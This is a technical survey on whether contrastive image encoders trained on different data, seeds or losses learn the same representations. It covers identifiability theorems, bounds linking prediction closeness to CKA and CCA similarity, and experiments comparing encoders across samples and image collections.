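The PMI arguments compare ideal solutions with each other, while another line of theory compares a learned representation with the hidden factors that produced the data, such as an object's position and color and the direction of the light. Suppose two encoders each recover the same list of factors $z$ up to a rotation, so that $f_1=Q_1z$ and $f_2=Q_2z$. Then $f_1=Q_1Q_2^\top f_2$, so the encoders also match each other up to a rotation.

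A representation is identifiable if the training objective determines it except for a stated kind of change, such as a rotation. Some identifiability theorems relate a learned representation to the true factors. Others relate two learned representations to each other and leave open whether either contains the true factors. *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (2024) stresses this difference. Nobody knows the true factors of ordinary photographs, so researchers test recovery on data they generate themselves.

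### Recovery up to a rotation

Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process*, proved that a contrastive encoder can recover the true factors. They assume that each observation is $x=g(z)$, where $z$ is a list of $N$ factors scaled to length one. The generator $g$ can be any function that never gives the same observation for two different lists. The factors are spread evenly over the unit sphere. The positive partner of $g(z)$ is $g(\tilde z)$, where $\tilde z$ follows a von Mises–Fisher distribution, a bell-shaped distribution on the sphere:

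$$p(\tilde z\mid z)\propto \exp(\kappa\, z^\top\tilde z).$$

A larger $\kappa$ keeps partners closer together. The encoder $f$ must be flexible enough to reach the minimum of the loss, and its output must have as many dimensions as there are factors.

The proof follows the combined map from factors to representation, $h(z)=f(g(z))$. With unlimited negatives, the InfoNCE loss becomes, up to a constant, the cross-entropy between the true distribution of partners and the model's own distribution, which is proportional to $\exp(h(z)^\top h(\tilde z)/\tau)$. Cross-entropy is lowest when the two distributions are equal. If the encoder's outputs have the right length, this means that

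$$h(z)^\top h(\tilde z)=\tau\kappa\, z^\top\tilde z$$

for all $z$ and $\tilde z$, so $h$ preserves every angle. Only a rotation or reflection, combined with a uniform change of scale, can do that. To see why, take the factor axes $e_1,\dots,e_N$. Their images $h(e_i)$ are also at right angles to one another, and the inner product of $h(z)$ with each one is proportional to $z_i$. The representation therefore contains the original coordinates, measured along rotated axes.

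The result can't be stronger than this, because the distribution of pairs depends only on angles. If all the factors were rotated and the generator adjusted to compensate, the data would be the same. A single coordinate of the representation may therefore mix hue with position. Zimmermann and colleagues also consider factors that fill a box instead of a sphere. If the probability that two points are paired depends on a distance without rotational symmetry, such as the sum of absolute differences, and the loss uses the same distance, the encoder recovers each factor separately, up to order, sign and scale.

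The theorem implies that representations learned from two datasets agree up to rotation and scale if both datasets have the same factors, spread evenly over the sphere, and both have partners drawn from a von Mises–Fisher distribution. The generators may differ, so one dataset could consist of images and the other of sounds, as long as each observation determines all the factors. The value of $\kappa$ may also differ, since it only affects the scale.

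The requirement of an even spread is much harder to satisfy. A collection of mostly daytime photographs and one of mostly night photographs cannot both be spread evenly over the same brightness factor. Redefining the brightness scale separately for each collection could make both spreads even, but the two scales would then be stretched differently, and a rotation would no longer map one encoder's outputs onto the other's.

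### Tests with known factors

Zimmermann and colleagues tested the theorem with ten factors and a random neural network as the generator. They trained an encoder on the network's outputs and measured how much of the variance in the true factors a linear regression on the encoder's representation could explain. This share, $R^2$, was 99.4 percent when all the assumptions held. An encoder trained directly on the true factors reached 99.7 percent, and a regression on the raw observations reached 67 percent.

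Breaking the assumptions lowered the score surprisingly little. It stayed above 99 percent when partners were much closer together than the loss was designed for, or when their distribution had a different shape. With unbounded factors that followed a normal or Laplace distribution, it was at least 98 percent. It fell sharply only when the factors as a whole were more concentrated than the partners of a given input, which made positive pairs hard to tell from negative ones.

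The factors were harder to recover from images. The same researchers rendered 250,000 pictures of an object from ten known factors, including the object's position, rotation and color and the position of a spotlight. An encoder whose output space and loss suited these factors recovered them with an $R^2$ of 96.7 percent. Confining the output to the unit sphere, as most contrastive methods do, lowered this to 65.7 percent, because the true factors filled a box. Making the positive pairs with standard image augmentations, such as random crops and recoloring, lowered it further, to 45.5 percent.

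These scores are only indirect evidence about convergence. A regression allows any linear map, so a high $R^2$ does not confirm the rotation that the theorem guarantees. Two encoders with low $R^2$ could still learn similar representations, since both could miss the same factors.

### Augmentations decide which factors survive

Common augmentations leave some factors unchanged. Recoloring a photograph of a dog, for example, doesn't change the dog's position. *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) defines content as the factors that are always the same within a positive pair, and style as the factors that may change. Style may depend on content, but every style factor must have some chance of changing.

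They prove that an encoder learns all of the content and none of the style if it gives both members of a pair the same representation and spreads its outputs as evenly as possible. InfoNCE approaches this objective as the number of negatives grows. Representing style would only separate the members of a pair, while spreading the outputs fully requires every content factor. The encoder must have exactly as many output dimensions as there are content factors, and *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* (2026) points out that this number must be known in advance.

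The theorem determines the content only up to an invertible function, which can be nonlinear and so may change distances and even nearest neighbors. This is weaker than agreement up to a linear map. *Aligned, yet distinct* (2026) describes corresponding results for pairs from two modalities, where the content is the factors the modalities share.

To see which factors real augmentations preserve, von Kügelgen and colleagues rendered images of seven kinds of object, trained encoders with different augmentations, and tried to predict each factor from the representation. The table gives accuracy for the object's class, where guessing would score about 0.14, and $R^2$ for the other factors.

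| How the positive pairs were made | Object class | Object position | Spotlight position | Object hue | Background hue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Color distortion | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Small crops | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Small crops and color distortion | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.30 | 0.02 |

With small crops alone, the encoder learned only the background hue of the factors in the table, probably because background color is visible in most crops and is enough to match them. Once color distortion made this shortcut useless, the encoder learned the object's class perfectly. Two encoders trained on the same images with different augmentations can therefore have almost nothing in common.

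For two datasets, the theorem implies agreement on content if the augmentations leave the same factors unchanged in both. Using the same augmentation program does not ensure this. Most crops of a product photograph show the product, but two crops of a street scene may show different objects. Object identity would then be content in the first dataset and partly style in the second.

The rotation result also fails when some factors never change within a pair. *The Loss Is Not Enough* proves that a distorted representation then has a lower loss than any rotation of the true factors. Slightly shrinking the changing factors brings partners closer together and barely affects how evenly the outputs are spread. In simulations with three coordinates, keeping one fixed within each pair lowered the $R^2$ of a general-purpose encoder from at least 0.99 to between 0.05 and 0.25 for four of five generators.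 This is consistent with the robustness that Zimmermann and colleagues found, because every factor in their simulations still varied within pairs.

Encoders designed to mirror the generator still reached at least 0.88. Architecture can therefore determine aspects of the representation that the loss does not, so two real encoders might agree partly because they share an architecture.

A more realistic assumption is that augmentations change every factor, but some much more than others. Rusak, Reizinger and colleagues (2024) analyze this case in *InfoNCE*. In their simulations, the ordinary InfoNCE loss recovered the stable factors but almost nothing of the variable ones. They modified the loss to learn a separate weight for each dimension, and proved that the modified loss recovers all the factors up to a rotation that mixes only factors with equal variability. Learners trained on two datasets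 could then reach representations that match up to a rotation, even if the datasets differ in how much each factor changes within pairs.

On real images from ImageNet, the modified loss retained more information but made the encoder less useful for classification. The average accuracy of detecting which augmentations had been applied rose from 74.4 to 79.3 percent, while classification accuracy fell from 68.2 to 59.0 percent. Rusak and colleagues attribute the problem mainly to the augmentations. When they mapped augmented digits back to the factors of a generative model, the factors of paired images did not follow the bell-shaped distribution that the theory assumes, and sometimes formed two separate clusters.

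### Two models that make the same predictions

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, avoid assumptions about hidden factors by comparing two trained models directly. Their theorem covers any model that chooses among a set $S$ of candidates with probabilities

$$p(y\mid x,S)=\frac{\exp\big(f(x)^\top g(y)\big)}{\sum_{y'\in S}\exp\big(f(x)^\top g(y')\big)}.$$

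Here $g$ is a second encoder that represents the candidates. The family includes contrastive learners, ordinary classifiers and language models that predict the next word.

Suppose two models with $M$-dimensional representations give the same probabilities for every input and candidate set. Dividing the probability of candidate $y_A$ by that of $y_B$ cancels the denominators, and taking logarithms leaves

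$$\big(g_1(y_A)-g_1(y_B)\big)^\top f_1(x)=\big(g_2(y_A)-g_2(y_B)\big)^\top f_2(x).$$

Repeating this for $M$ pairs of candidates, and placing the difference vectors in the columns of two matrices $L_1$ and $L_2$, gives $L_1^\top f_1(x)=L_2^\top f_2(x)$. If both matrices are invertible, then

$$f_1(x)=(L_1^\top)^{-1}L_2^\top f_2(x),$$

so one fixed linear map connects the two models' representations of every input.

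The diversity condition requires that some choice of pairs make both matrices invertible. This means the candidates must vary in every direction of the representation space. A 512-dimensional model needs at least 513 candidates, and a collection of millions of captions has far more than that.

The experiments are consistent with the theorem. Roeder and colleagues trained pairs of contrastive models to match the top of a small photograph with its bottom. The models' representations became more linearly similar, as measured by CCA, with longer training, more data and wider networks. Across four released versions of the language model GPT-2, the final layers, which the theorem covers, were more alike than three earlier layers were. These experiments varied the amount of data and the size of the models, but did not compare models trained on data from different sources.

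The source of the data matters because the theorem assumes equal predictions, and learners trained on two datasets may not make equal predictions if different things appear together in each. Their predictions can be equal only if the ideal scores for the two datasets differ by at most a term that depends on the image alone.

The argument extends to datasets that weight images and captions separately, where the ideal scores differ by an image term and a caption term. The image term cancels in the subtraction, while the caption terms add the same fixed vector to every image's equation. The result is a linear map plus a shift, neither of which affects CCA. But this requires both models to reach their ideal scores, which real encoders only approximate.

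### Nearly equal predictions are not enough

Even two models trained on the same data rarely make exactly the same predictions. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) proves that nearly equal predictions do not imply a nearly linear relation between the models' representations. The paper measures the difference in predictions by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the extra cross-entropy loss from using one model's probabilities when the other's are correct.

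A small example illustrates the construction. Suppose a classifier places cat, dog, truck and ship at the east, north, west and south points of a circle. Each image sits at the point for its label, and the vectors that represent the labels point the same way but have length 10. A second classifier swaps dog and truck, moving the images along with their labels. Both classifiers give the correct label a probability of about 99.99 percent, and the KL divergence between them is only about 0.0005. Yet no linear map converts one classifier's representations into the other's, because cat and truck are at opposite points in the first and at right angles in the second.

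The two classifiers disagree only about which wrong labels are least likely. These labels have such small probabilities that the disagreement hardly affects the loss, and lengthening the label vectors makes the disagreement even smaller. In a simulation by Nielsen and colleagues, increasing the length from 3 to 18 lowered the KL divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the average CCA correlation stayed at or below 0.001.

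A similar rearrangement appeared in classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. Trucks lay between automobiles and ships in one model, and between automobiles and horses in another. The two models had almost equal test losses, at 1.19 and 1.18, but their CCA score was only 0.55. Equally good models can therefore have different representations, although these two also differed substantially in their predictions, with a KL divergence of about 1.1. The representations had only two dimensions, which may have made such rearrangements more likely by forcing ten classes into a ring.

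A different measure of closeness does give a guarantee. It compares the logarithms of the two models' probabilities, after rescaling them, and measures how much the differences vary across inputs and labels. Using logarithms makes it sensitive to differences between tiny probabilities, such as one in a million and one in a billion. If this distance is at most $\epsilon$, then the dissimilarity between the representations, on a scale where 0 means a perfect match, is at most $2M\epsilon$, where $M$ is the number of dimensions. For 512 dimensions, the bound is informative only when $\epsilon$ is below about 0.001, whereas the distance between the CIFAR-10 classifiers was about 1.55.

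In practice, similarity may not need such a strict bound. When the researchers trained networks of different widths on an artificial classification task, wider networks were closer to each other by this distance and had more similar representations. The researchers suggest that something about large networks favors solutions that are more similar than the loss requires.

A simpler guarantee came from Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*. A model's logits are its raw scores before they become probabilities. If $d$ is the root-mean-square distance between two models' logits, each centered to average zero over the labels, then

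$$\text{mean CCA}\ \ge\ 1-\frac{d^2}{M\mu_M},$$

where $\mu_M$ is the variance of one model's logits along the weakest of their $M$ main directions. The bound is therefore weak if a model barely uses one of its dimensions.

The same paper shows that a small KL divergence can guarantee similarity if no probability falls below some floor $p_{\min}$. The squared logit distance is then at most $4(\log p_{\min})^2/p_{\min}$ times the KL divergence. Contrastive encoders with unit-length outputs have such a floor, but it is far too low for this bound to be useful. With 256 candidates and a temperature of 0.1, the smallest possible probability is about $8\times10^{-12}$, which makes the multiplier about $3\times10^{14}$.

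The difference between the two measures also appeared in training. Nielsen and colleagues trained student networks to imitate a teacher, either by minimizing KL divergence or by matching logits. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, the students had similar accuracies of 48.0 and 49.3 percent, but their mean CCA with the teacher was 0.52 with KL divergence and 0.76 with matched logits.

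The 2026 guarantee would apply to contrastive learners trained on two datasets only if the learners gave similar centered scores to all candidates, including images and captions that almost never occur together. Neither dataset is likely to contain much information about such pairs, and the loss barely penalizes errors on them once the model assigns nearly all the probability to the true partner.

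## Encoders trained on separate samples from one source

Two training sets differ most mildly when they differ only by chance, for example if two laboratories each draw 500,000 images at random from one large collection. Both samples follow the same distribution, so the ideal scores are the same. If the laboratories also use the same loss, their encoders can disagree for two main reasons. The samples may be too small to determine the ideal solution, or the randomness of training may lead to different solutions. Training twice on the same sample with different seeds isolates the second cause.

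### How much data exact agreement needs

Shi and colleagues measured the effect of sample size in their small artificial world, where a computer can find the best kernel for any sample. The world has 256 equally common inputs in 16 clusters. A fixed kernel $K_\star$ determines how often two inputs occur together:

$$P(x'\mid x)\propto \exp\big(K_\star(x,x')/t\big),\qquad t=0.3 .$$

Each training example consists of an input, its partner and one negative. Each run draws its own examples and finds the kernel with the lowest loss on them. Every local minimum of the loss is a global minimum here, so the starting weights don't affect the result and the runs differ only in their samples.

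If two learners both use InfoNCE, their kernels provably approach $K_\star$ as the samples grow, so every continuous measure of disagreement between the learners' distances falls to zero. The same holds for two learners that both use the spectral contrastive loss, although their common limit is a different kernel.

Exact agreement on the order of distances is harder to reach, because a small error can reverse two nearly equal distances. The standard error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$, where $N$ is the number of examples. For two learners to agree 90 percent of the time on which of two distances is longer, each must be right about 95 percent of the time, so the gap between the distances must be about 1.6 times the standard error. Halving the gap quadruples the data needed. If the two distances are exactly equal, the learners agree only half the time, however much data they have.

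Distances between unrelated inputs take the longest to learn. An encoder learns how similar two inputs are mainly from examples in which they occur together, and the frequency of these examples is proportional to $e^{-D/(2t)}$, where $D$ is the squared distance between the two representations. At $t=0.3$, two inputs whose representations are at right angles ($D=2$) occur together about 28 times less often than two inputs with almost the same representation. At $t=0.1$, the ratio would be about 22,000.

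To test the theory, Shi and colleagues paired InfoNCE learners with spectral learners and checked whether the 28 distances among eight inputs were in the same order for both learners in each pair. With up to $2^{28}$ examples (about 270 million), none of the 96 pairs agreed. Seven pairs agreed at $2^{31}$ examples, and 94 agreed at $2^{34}$ (about 17 billion). Before the runs, the researchers had calculated that 90 percent of pairs would agree at about $2^{33.75}$ examples.

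Seventeen billion examples is more than 500,000 for each pair of inputs in this world, but the learners reached looser agreement with far fewer. With about a million examples, or 32 per pair, the mKNN overlap for $k=10$ already averaged 0.81 for two InfoNCE learners, 0.74 for two spectral learners and 0.76 for one of each, whereas unrelated kernels would average 0.04.

The distances themselves never matched across the two losses, even after both sets were scaled to the same mean, because the spectral loss compresses long distances. Squared distances of 0.5, 1 and 2 for the InfoNCE learner become about 1.13, 1.62 and 1.93 for the spectral learner, so the ratio of the longest to the shortest falls from 4 to 1.7.

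More data made this difference clearer but did not remove it. With $2^{40}$ examples, the largest gap between scaled distances settled at 0.348, the limit the theorem gives. Mathematically reversing the compression reduced the gap to about 0.0006, close to the gap between two runs with the same loss.

### Contrastive networks on separate samples

Real networks can't adjust each similarity separately, so Shi and colleagues also trained small convolutional encoders on CIFAR-5m, a set of millions of computer-generated images in the style of CIFAR-10. Each run had its own starting weights, training sample, data order and augmentations. Two samples of 500,000 images would overlap by about a tenth if the runs drew from a pool of five million, as the same researchers' classifiers did. The researchers compared the encoders' 128-dimensional outputs on 2,048 held-out images.

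| Losses of the two encoders | Mean mKNN overlap, $k=10$ |
|---|---|
| InfoNCE and InfoNCE | 0.715 |
| Spectral and spectral | 0.640 |
| InfoNCE and spectral | 0.313 |

These figures are for runs with 500,000 training images each and an InfoNCE temperature of 0.2. Random agreement would score about 0.005. Two InfoNCE encoders trained on mostly different images agreed on about seven of each image's ten nearest neighbors. This agreement is strong but well short of the identical kernels that the theorem predicts for unlimited data.

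Changing the loss mattered far more than changing the sample. On all ten measures, every pair with different losses disagreed more than every pair with the same loss. In the artificial world, by contrast, pairs with different losses shared about as many neighbors as pairs with the same loss. Even changing the temperature had a large effect. InfoNCE encoders trained at temperatures of 0.2 and 0.5 failed to agree on nine of the ten measures, although the theory for exact solutions predicts that changing the temperature only rescales distances.

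The effect of sample size is harder to interpret. Shi and colleagues counted a pair of encoders as agreeing if they differed no more than the most dissimilar of 24 same-loss trial pairs trained on 150,000 images. By this standard, all same-loss pairs agreed on all ten measures at 500,000 images. At 50,000 images, InfoNCE pairs at a temperature of 0.2 agreed on neighbors but not on CKA, while spectral pairs did the reverse. InfoNCE pairs at 0.5 still agreed on all ten measures.

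Each of these runs processed five million images, counting repeats, so the smaller samples were used 100 times and the larger ones 10 times. The number of training steps was the same, which suggests that having more distinct images improved agreement. Training length also mattered, since neither loss gave reliable agreement on any of the ten measures after only 10 passes over 50,000 images.

Shi and colleagues expected more data to improve agreement on nearby images faster than on distant ones, because rare pairs carry little information in the artificial world. In the trained networks, agreement on distant images improved faster. Networks estimate the distance between two images partly from what they have learned about similar images, so how often a pair occurs may be a poor guide to how well they learn it.

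### Separating the seed from the data

The contrastive runs differed in both seed and sample, so the overlap of 0.715 can't be used to work out how much of the remaining disagreement came from each. Separating the two effects would take a matching set of contrastive runs on one shared sample. The closest substitute is an exploratory test by Shi and colleagues on image classifiers. With 25,000 training images, classifiers that shared a training set differed less, on average, than classifiers with separate ones on every measure, so the choice of sample had an effect beyond that of the seed.

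Classifiers may be a poor stand-in for contrastive encoders, however. Two classifiers trained on 250,000 images each, without weight decay (a penalty on large weights) on their final layers, shared on average only 19 percent of their outputs' ten nearest neighbors. A classifier's loss rewards it for separating the classes and depends little on how images are arranged within a class. A contrastive encoder has to tell individual images apart, which probably makes its neighborhoods more reproducible.

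Different seeds alone can also permanently prevent two runs from agreeing. Shi and colleagues show this with a linear autoencoder, which compresses its input with one matrix and reconstructs it with another. The second matrix can undo any stretch that the first applies, so the loss doesn't determine the stretch. Plain gradient descent leaves a stretch that depends on the starting weights. None of 48 pairs of runs came within the chosen tolerance for neighbors, distances or CKA at any sample size, nor did any of 500 pairs trained on the exact distribution. With weight decay, at least 47 of 48 pairs agreed once each run had 4,096 examples.

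InfoNCE with unit-length outputs does penalize such a stretch, so the final outputs of a contrastive encoder should be less vulnerable to it. But people who use SimCLR usually discard the projection head, its last few layers, and keep the features below. The head can compensate for some distortions of those features, so two runs could agree closely on the outputs that the loss compares but less closely on the features that people use.

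### Overlapping and disjoint training sets

In *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) took two training sets of fixed size and varied the fraction $\alpha$ of examples they shared from 0 to 1. The sets are separate samples from one source at $\alpha=0$ and identical at $\alpha=1$, where any remaining difference between the models comes from the randomness of training.

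Li and colleagues trained image classifiers, small language models that predict the next word, and variational autoencoders, which compress and reconstruct images, but no contrastive models. They trained ten pairs of models for each image setting and six for each text setting. They measured CKA on held-out data from the same source and on unfamiliar data, such as house numbers for models trained on CIFAR-10.

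CKA rose with overlap in nearly all settings, with some exceptions among the variational autoencoders. The trend shows that particular examples affect the representation when training sets are small. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so two disjoint sets can have at most 25,000 each. Shi and colleagues also found that sharing data made classifiers more similar at that size. The overlap experiments did not test whether the effect fades as both sets grow.

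Li and colleagues also varied how much the models' tasks overlapped. In one experiment, both models received the same pictures of colored shapes and digits, but one might learn to name the shape and the other the digit. CKA rose as the two models' labels shared more attributes. In contrastive learning, the rule for making positive pairs plays the role of the task, and von Kügelgen and colleagues' augmentation experiments showed that this rule can determine which factors an encoder learns.

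In a second experiment, Li and colleagues increased the number of classes shared by both training sets, which raised data and task overlap together. CKA generally rose, but it fell on familiar test images from CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. They attribute the drop to features being more spread out when the models share more classes, but this cannot be the whole explanation because CKA ignores uniform scaling. The test images may also have contributed, since a test on only a few shared classes mostly measures whether both models separate those classes.

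Li and colleagues compared data overlap and task overlap by calculating the mutual information between the level of overlap and CKA. It was 0.360 for data overlap, 0.566 for task overlap and 0.747 for both together. Mutual information measures how predictably CKA changed with overlap, not how much it changed, and the task-only figure comes from a different dataset. The ranking is therefore weak evidence that tasks matter more than data.

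An earlier study found that the choice of sample can have almost no effect on what an image generator learns. Kadkhodaie, Guth and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, trained pairs of denoisers, the networks that diffusion models use to turn noise into images, on sets with no images in common. With enough training images, the two networks learned nearly the same score function, which gives the direction in which a noisy image should change to become more probable, and therefore nearly the same probability distribution. The generated images also differed from the training images, so the networks had not simply memorized their data.

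This result concerns the denoisers' outputs, which are easier to compare than their internal representations. A score function has one value per pixel, and the pixels are the same for both networks, so the outputs can be compared directly, without correcting for an unknown rotation. But two denoisers could compute the same function with quite different internal features.

Kadkhodaie and colleagues also found that the denoisers were biased toward wave-like patterns that follow the contours of an image, even on artificial image classes for which these patterns were not the best choice. Two networks with the same architecture can therefore agree partly because they share a bias, even one that suits the data poorly.

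### When an image's only partner is its own copy

Such biases may matter even more in contrastive learning, because a finite sample of images can fail to determine a unique best solution. In the artificial world, an input appears with many different partners, and the frequencies of these pairs determine how close each pair should be. In training like SimCLR's, an augmented view of an image has only one positive partner, the other view of the same image.

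Suppose each image has just two fixed views, $x$ and $x'$. Neither view is ever paired with anything else, so making them more similar always lowers the loss. The balance between competing partners that determined $K_\star$ is therefore missing. Shi and colleagues prove that in this case the training loss has no positive definite minimizer at any temperature, meaning no minimizer in which the inputs' vectors are linearly independent. If a minimizer exists, it lies on the boundary of the set of possible kernels.

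If an encoder can place each training image anywhere, and every other image is equally likely to be a negative, the loss on the sample does not favor placing a cat near other cats. Swapping the positions of a cat and a truck, moving both views of each, leaves the set of points unchanged. The two pairs only exchange the distances between their views, so the total loss stays the same.

Two things restore the missing information in practice. Augmentation creates new views throughout training, and a crop of one image may closely resemble a crop of another, which links the two images. Networks also tend to give similar outputs to images with similar pixels, so an update that moves the representation of one cat image usually moves those of other cat images with it. This tendency depends on the architecture.

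The overlap of 0.715 between InfoNCE encoders therefore can't come from the training loss alone. All the encoders in that experiment had the same architecture and were trained with the same kinds of augmentation. Encoders with different architectures might overlap less, even if their samples came from one source.

### The same data and seed with a different loss

Luthra, Mishra and Galanti (2025), in *On the Alignment Between Supervised and Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning*, examined the reverse case, in which two runs start from the same weights and receive the same batches and augmentations but use different losses. One run uses ordinary contrastive learning. The other uses class labels only to remove images of the same class from the negatives, so its positive pairs are still two views of one image.

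With $C$ equally common classes, about $1/C$ of the other images in a batch belong to the same class, so with many classes the two losses differ little. Small differences could still accumulate over thousands of steps. Luthra and colleagues bound this accumulation for a simplified version of training that adjusts the similarities directly. If $\Sigma_1$ and $\Sigma_2$ are the two runs' tables of cosine similarities, $B$ is the batch size and $\Lambda$ is the sum of the learning rates over all steps, then with high probability

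$$\lVert \Sigma_1-\Sigma_2\rVert_F\ \le\ \exp\!\left(\frac{\Lambda}{2\tau^2B}\right)\frac{\Lambda}{\tau\sqrt B}\,\Delta,\qquad \Delta=\frac{2e^{2/\tau}\left(\tfrac1C+\epsilon\right)}{1-\tfrac1C-\epsilon}.$$

$\epsilon$ allows for batches that happen to contain many images of one class. $\Delta$ limits the new discrepancy that the different losses introduce at each step. The exponential is there because an existing discrepancy can grow, since two runs with different similarities also make different updates. If $\rho$ is the distance between the centered kernels divided by the size of the first, then CKA is at least $(1-\rho)/(1+\rho)$.

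The bound predicts closer agreement with more classes and higher temperatures, but it is very loose. The factor $e^{2/\tau}$ is about 7 at a temperature of 1 and about 490 million at 0.1. Adding classes does little to tighten the bound once $1/C$ is smaller than $\epsilon$. For a batch of 1,024, a run of 1,000 steps and 99 percent confidence, $\epsilon$ is about 0.095, so this point comes at around 11 classes. Luthra and colleagues acknowledge that in large-scale training the guarantee can become vacuous after the first few epochs.

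Their experiments showed much closer agreement than the bound guarantees. After 1,000 epochs on Tiny-ImageNet, the two runs had a CKA of 0.87. Ordinary supervised contrastive learning, which pulls all images of a class together, had a CKA of only 0.043 with the unlabeled run. Agreement increased with the number of classes and was greatest at a temperature of 1, the highest of the three they tried. It declined when training continued far beyond 1,000 epochs.

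The two runs' weights moved further apart throughout training, even while their representations stayed similar. In one comparison, the runs' vectors were 85.7 degrees apart in weight space but 27.8 degrees apart in representation space for one class. Luthra and colleagues' bound on the weight gap can grow exponentially with training time, at a rate that depends on how sharply the loss surface curves. Distance between weights is a poor measure of what two networks have learned, since reordering the units of a layer changes the weights without changing the network's output.

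The proof depends on shared batches, so it doesn't extend to encoders trained on separate samples. Those encoders receive different images from the first step on, and adding classes does not make their updates more alike. The experiments also don't include a baseline of two unlabeled runs with different seeds, so it is unclear whether a CKA of 0.87 is higher than two ordinary contrastive runs would reach.

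## Image encoders trained on different image collections

Image collections can also differ in content. ImageNet consists mostly of photographs of objects, Places365 of scenes, and iNat21 of plants and animals. These differences can change the ideal solution, because different things appear together in each collection and the same augmentations may leave different factors unchanged. In that case, more data would not make the encoders' representations converge.

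Few researchers have trained the same contrastive architecture on different image collections and directly measured how similar the resulting representations are. Most of the evidence comes from transfer tests, surveys of public models and comparisons with brain recordings.

### What transfer tests reveal

Cole, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *When Does Contrastive Visual Representation Learning Work?*, used SimCLR to train a separate ResNet-50 encoder on a million images from each of four collections. They then froze each encoder and trained linear classifiers on its representations. The fourth collection, GLC20, contains remote-sensing images, which show the ground from above. The table gives the classifiers' accuracy, except in the GLC20 column, which gives mean average precision.

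| Encoder's training images | Tested on iNat21 | Tested on ImageNet | Tested on Places365 | Tested on GLC20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNat21 (species) | 0.493 | 0.519 | 0.416 | 0.707 |
| ImageNet (objects) | 0.373 | 0.644 | 0.486 | 0.716 |
| Places365 (scenes) | 0.292 | 0.491 | 0.501 | 0.693 |
| GLC20 (remote sensing) | 0.187 | 0.372 | 0.329 | 0.769 |

Each encoder beat the others on the collection it was trained on. The scene encoder beat the object encoder by only 1.5 percentage points on scenes, but the species encoder beat the object encoder by 12 points on species.

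If the ImageNet and iNat21 encoders differed only by an invertible linear map, linear classifiers trained on their representations should be about equally accurate. A 12-point gap in accuracy therefore suggests that the representations differ by more than such a map, at least on images of species. The encoders could still agree on coarser distinctions, such as between plants and birds.

Cole and colleagues also joined the two encoders' outputs into one longer representation. The combined representation scored 0.641 on ImageNet, against 0.647 for the ImageNet encoder alone, and 0.520 on iNat21, against 0.506 for the iNat21 encoder alone. Because the second encoder added little, they concluded that the two representations are largely redundant.

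The same results also show a large difference between the encoders. Adding the iNat21 encoder to the ImageNet encoder raised accuracy on species from 0.380 to 0.520, and adding the ImageNet encoder to the iNat21 encoder raised accuracy on ImageNet from 0.520 to 0.641. On the collection it was trained on, each encoder therefore already contained most of what the other could contribute, but it lacked much of the information needed for the other collection.

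Mixing the collections did not produce a more general encoder. An encoder trained on 250,000 images from each of the four collections scored 0.410 on iNat21, 0.574 on ImageNet and 0.482 on Places365. Encoders trained only on 250,000 images from the matching collection scored slightly higher, at 0.451, 0.608 and 0.485, even though the mixed encoder had 750,000 more training images.

Cole and colleagues suspect that diverse images make the contrastive task too easy. An encoder can tell a beetle from a satellite image without learning anything about beetles, so a mixed batch contains fewer useful negatives. If they are right, training on more diverse images won't necessarily give a contrastive learner a more general representation.

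In the same year, Kotar, Ilharco and colleagues tested 30 encoders, again all ResNet-50s, on 20 tasks in *Contrasting Contrastive Self-Supervised Representation Learning Pipelines*. To compare training collections, they took 1.3 million images each from ImageNet, Places365, Kinetics400 (frames from videos of human actions) and Taskonomy (indoor scenes). A fifth training set combined a quarter of each. They trained one encoder per set with MoCo v2, a standard contrastive method, and another with SwAV, which compares the clusters assigned to different views of an image.

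Kotar and colleagues matched each of the four collections with a task that used similar images. For each task, the best encoder was trained on the matching collection, and no encoder trained on the combined set excelled at every task. Random seeds are unlikely to explain such large differences, because when they trained three SwAV encoders that differed only in their seeds, task performance varied by less than 0.85 percent on average.

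Kotar and colleagues used CKA only to compare layers within each of these ten encoders. Layers were more similar within MoCo v2 encoders than within SwAV encoders, by 0.18 on average. This is a difference between training methods, and it does not show how similar an ImageNet encoder is to a Places365 encoder. The encoders would have been well suited to a direct comparison, since they shared an architecture and had equal amounts of data.

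Both studies used small collections by current standards, and Cole and colleagues warned that their findings might not hold at larger scales. *DINOv3* (2025) describes a later encoder trained on 1.7 billion web images, and reports competitive or record results when larger systems for object detection, segmentation, depth estimation and 3D understanding are built on it. One encoder can thus serve many purposes when trained on enough data. But DINOv3 differs from the earlier encoders in architecture and training method as well as training data, and its method is not contrastive, so its results don't overturn the earlier finding on mixing collections.

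### Why similar accuracy is not similar representation

Two encoders can have different representations but equal accuracy, though unequal accuracy can reveal a difference. A transfer test trains a new classifier for each encoder, and that classifier can compensate for even a severe stretching of the representation space. The arrangement of images within a class also doesn't affect accuracy as long as the classes remain separable. Two encoders with 50 percent accuracy could classify the same images correctly, or opposite halves of the test set.

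*Data-Efficient ConvNeXt Pretraining for High-Resolution Sentinel-1 GRD SAR Representation Learning* (2026) uses CKA to compare encoders pretrained on different fractions of a satellite radar dataset with the encoder trained on all of it. On a set of flood images, CKA was 0.807 for the encoder trained on 10 percent of the data, 0.733 at 25 percent, 0.726 at 50 percent and 0.855 at 75 percent. Accuracy on the flood task did not dip in the same way. Even an untrained network scored about 0.65 to 0.70, which the researchers attribute to the architecture, so a CKA of 0.73 is only slightly above the score without training.

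*Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (Ciernik et al., 2025) compared 64 vision models and found that the link between accuracy and similarity depends on the test images. On ImageNet, many pairs of highly accurate models had low CKA. On Flowers and Pets, which each cover a single kind of subject, models that performed well also had similar representations.

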